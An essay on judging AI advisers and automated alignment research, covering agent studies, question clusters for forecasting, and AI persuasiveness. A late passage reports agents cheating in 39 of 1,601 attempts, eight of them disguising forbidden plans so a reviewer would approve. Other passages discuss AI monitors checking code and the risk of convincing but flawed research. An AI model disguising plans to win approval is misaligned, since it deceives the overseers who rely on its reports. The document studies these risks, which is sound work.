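Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it could measure its progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using it for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each team of five agents tried to fix one fault in a small language model, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score for how much of the gap to perfect behaviour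 the method had closed. The agents shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

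In a further experiment, agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. This suggests that current agents don't need a person to tell them which method to try first. It doesn't show that they can choose what to work on, because people had already chosen the ten faults and the tests that defined success. The comparison is also imperfect, because the agents could abandon the human idea and all of them had read the same literature survey.

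The agents usually chose the dominant approach in that literature. Of their methods for addressing the tendency to agree with users, 98% were variations on one idea. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method did much better on one fault in simulated conversations and worse on another, so novelty was not a reliable sign of a good direction.

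The two studies used the same model, so the difference in feedback probably explains much of the difference in results. An agent that gets a score every half hour can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the best, but with an open question it has to judge whether an idea has failed or only the experiment has. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to show up only in work that lasts days, which would leave agents fewer attempts, and new faults will have no test at all. They propose training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs the experiment. These predictions could be checked quickly, so developers could build a track record of an AI system's judgment about experiments, though not about which problems matter.

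### Research that is hard to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. It is harder to evaluate what he calls conceptual alignment research, such as deciding what it means for an AI system to be honest or whether a safety test measures the right thing. He hopes AI systems can do a huge amount of the checkable work first, and that this will help people automate the rest safely.

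A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress, so companies will want AI systems that are good at it, and alignment may benefit. Carlsmith agrees that there will be such pressure, but replies that scientists in other fields can usually test a concept against experiments, even if somebody has to interpret the results. Another objection is that even if developers train a system to produce insights people can verify, they won't know how many others it is missing, which is the problem of the projects nobody pursued.

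*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce compelling research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems would notice. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. Kirgis and colleagues' graders spotted the flaws in the agents' papers, but the graders had spent months on the same questions. There may be nobody with that experience on a new conceptual problem.

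### Judging the process

When results come late or never, an evaluator can examine how an adviser reached a recommendation, which also avoids outcome bias. This is easier with AI systems, because they can leave a full log of their work, while a human strategist's reasoning is mostly private.

Some of the problems in Kirgis and colleagues' study were visible in the logs before anyone graded a paper. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Chen and colleagues used a stricter procedure, in which each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training and could not edit it after seeing the results. An AI monitor checked that the agent's code matched the description. A strategic adviser could do something similar by recording, before the client decides, which options it considered,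 what it expects from each, and what evidence would change its mind.

A careful process can still lead to a bad choice. Kirgis and colleagues' agents would have done well on many checklists, because they dropped their more marketable claims when the data didn't support them and supplied code to reproduce every result. Graders may also reward whatever is easiest to see. In Forscher and colleagues' study, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the applicant, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count.

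Evaluators can test a checklist for judging reasoning on forecasts that have resolved. They could use it to grade the reasoning behind several hundred forecasts without knowing the outcomes, then check whether the forecasts with better grades had better Brier scores. If they didn't, there would be little reason to trust the checklist on strategies. A checklist that passed this test might still fail on strategies, since good reasoning about next month's oil price may look different from good reasoning about the next twenty years.

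### Splitting a strategy into questions that resolve

Philip Tetlock has proposed another approach, called question clusters, that uses many smaller questions which together bear on a broad one. For example, nobody can score an answer to whether the Korean peninsula is drifting towards war, but questions about missile tests, cyberattacks or talks will resolve within a year.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are the best way to fight colds. Two advisers, one favouring vaccines and the other cleaner air, agree on three questions for 2030: whether a trial will halve infections, whether protection will last a year, and whether most people will say they want the vaccine. They also agree that each has a 60% chance of a yes if vaccines are the best route and a 40% chance if they aren't. Each yes multiplies the odds that vaccines are best by 1.5, so three independent yeses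 would raise the funder's estimate from 30% to 59%. If all three answers depended on one vaccine's success, so that the second and third added no information, the estimate would rise only to 39%.

Clusters let us check some of an adviser's predictions within a few years. Advisers also have to say in advance what would count against them, so they can't easily reinterpret a failure. But no outcome tests the 60% and 40% that connect the small questions to the strategy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about 2100. The cluster also contains no results for air cleaning unless somebody pays to try it.

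Before testing whether AI agents can do research, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to forecast separate parts of the result. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the graders would give a paper at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original authors. The papers failed, but the agents made a few minor findings. Nine of the 11 people who answered another question expected technical errors that the agents couldn't fix, but no such errors occurred. Two papers are too few to score the probabilities, but the separate questions showed that the group had underestimated the agents' engineering, which a single forecast about "automating research" would have hidden.

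### Convincing advice

A client who can't check a strategy may judge it by how convincing the case for it is, and AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched and practised in advance, and could win £1,000 bonuses.

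The AI system's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. But the number of facts in an argument is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right, especially if the adviser selected the facts. Clients may therefore give too much weight to a long answer with hundreds of sources.

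AI systems may also write their arguments to win the evaluator's approval. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of these, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it, but none of the eight produced a leading method. Persuasive skill in conversation doesn't always carry over to research. The graders of Kirgis and colleagues' papers found the writing dense and hard to follow.

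Clients can reduce the problem by requiring every adviser to use the same short format and by asking someone who knows the subject, and hasn't talked to the adviser, to grade the recommendation. They can also ask the same AI system to argue for the opposite strategy. If its case for malaria is as convincing as its case for colds, the client should ignore how convincing either sounded.
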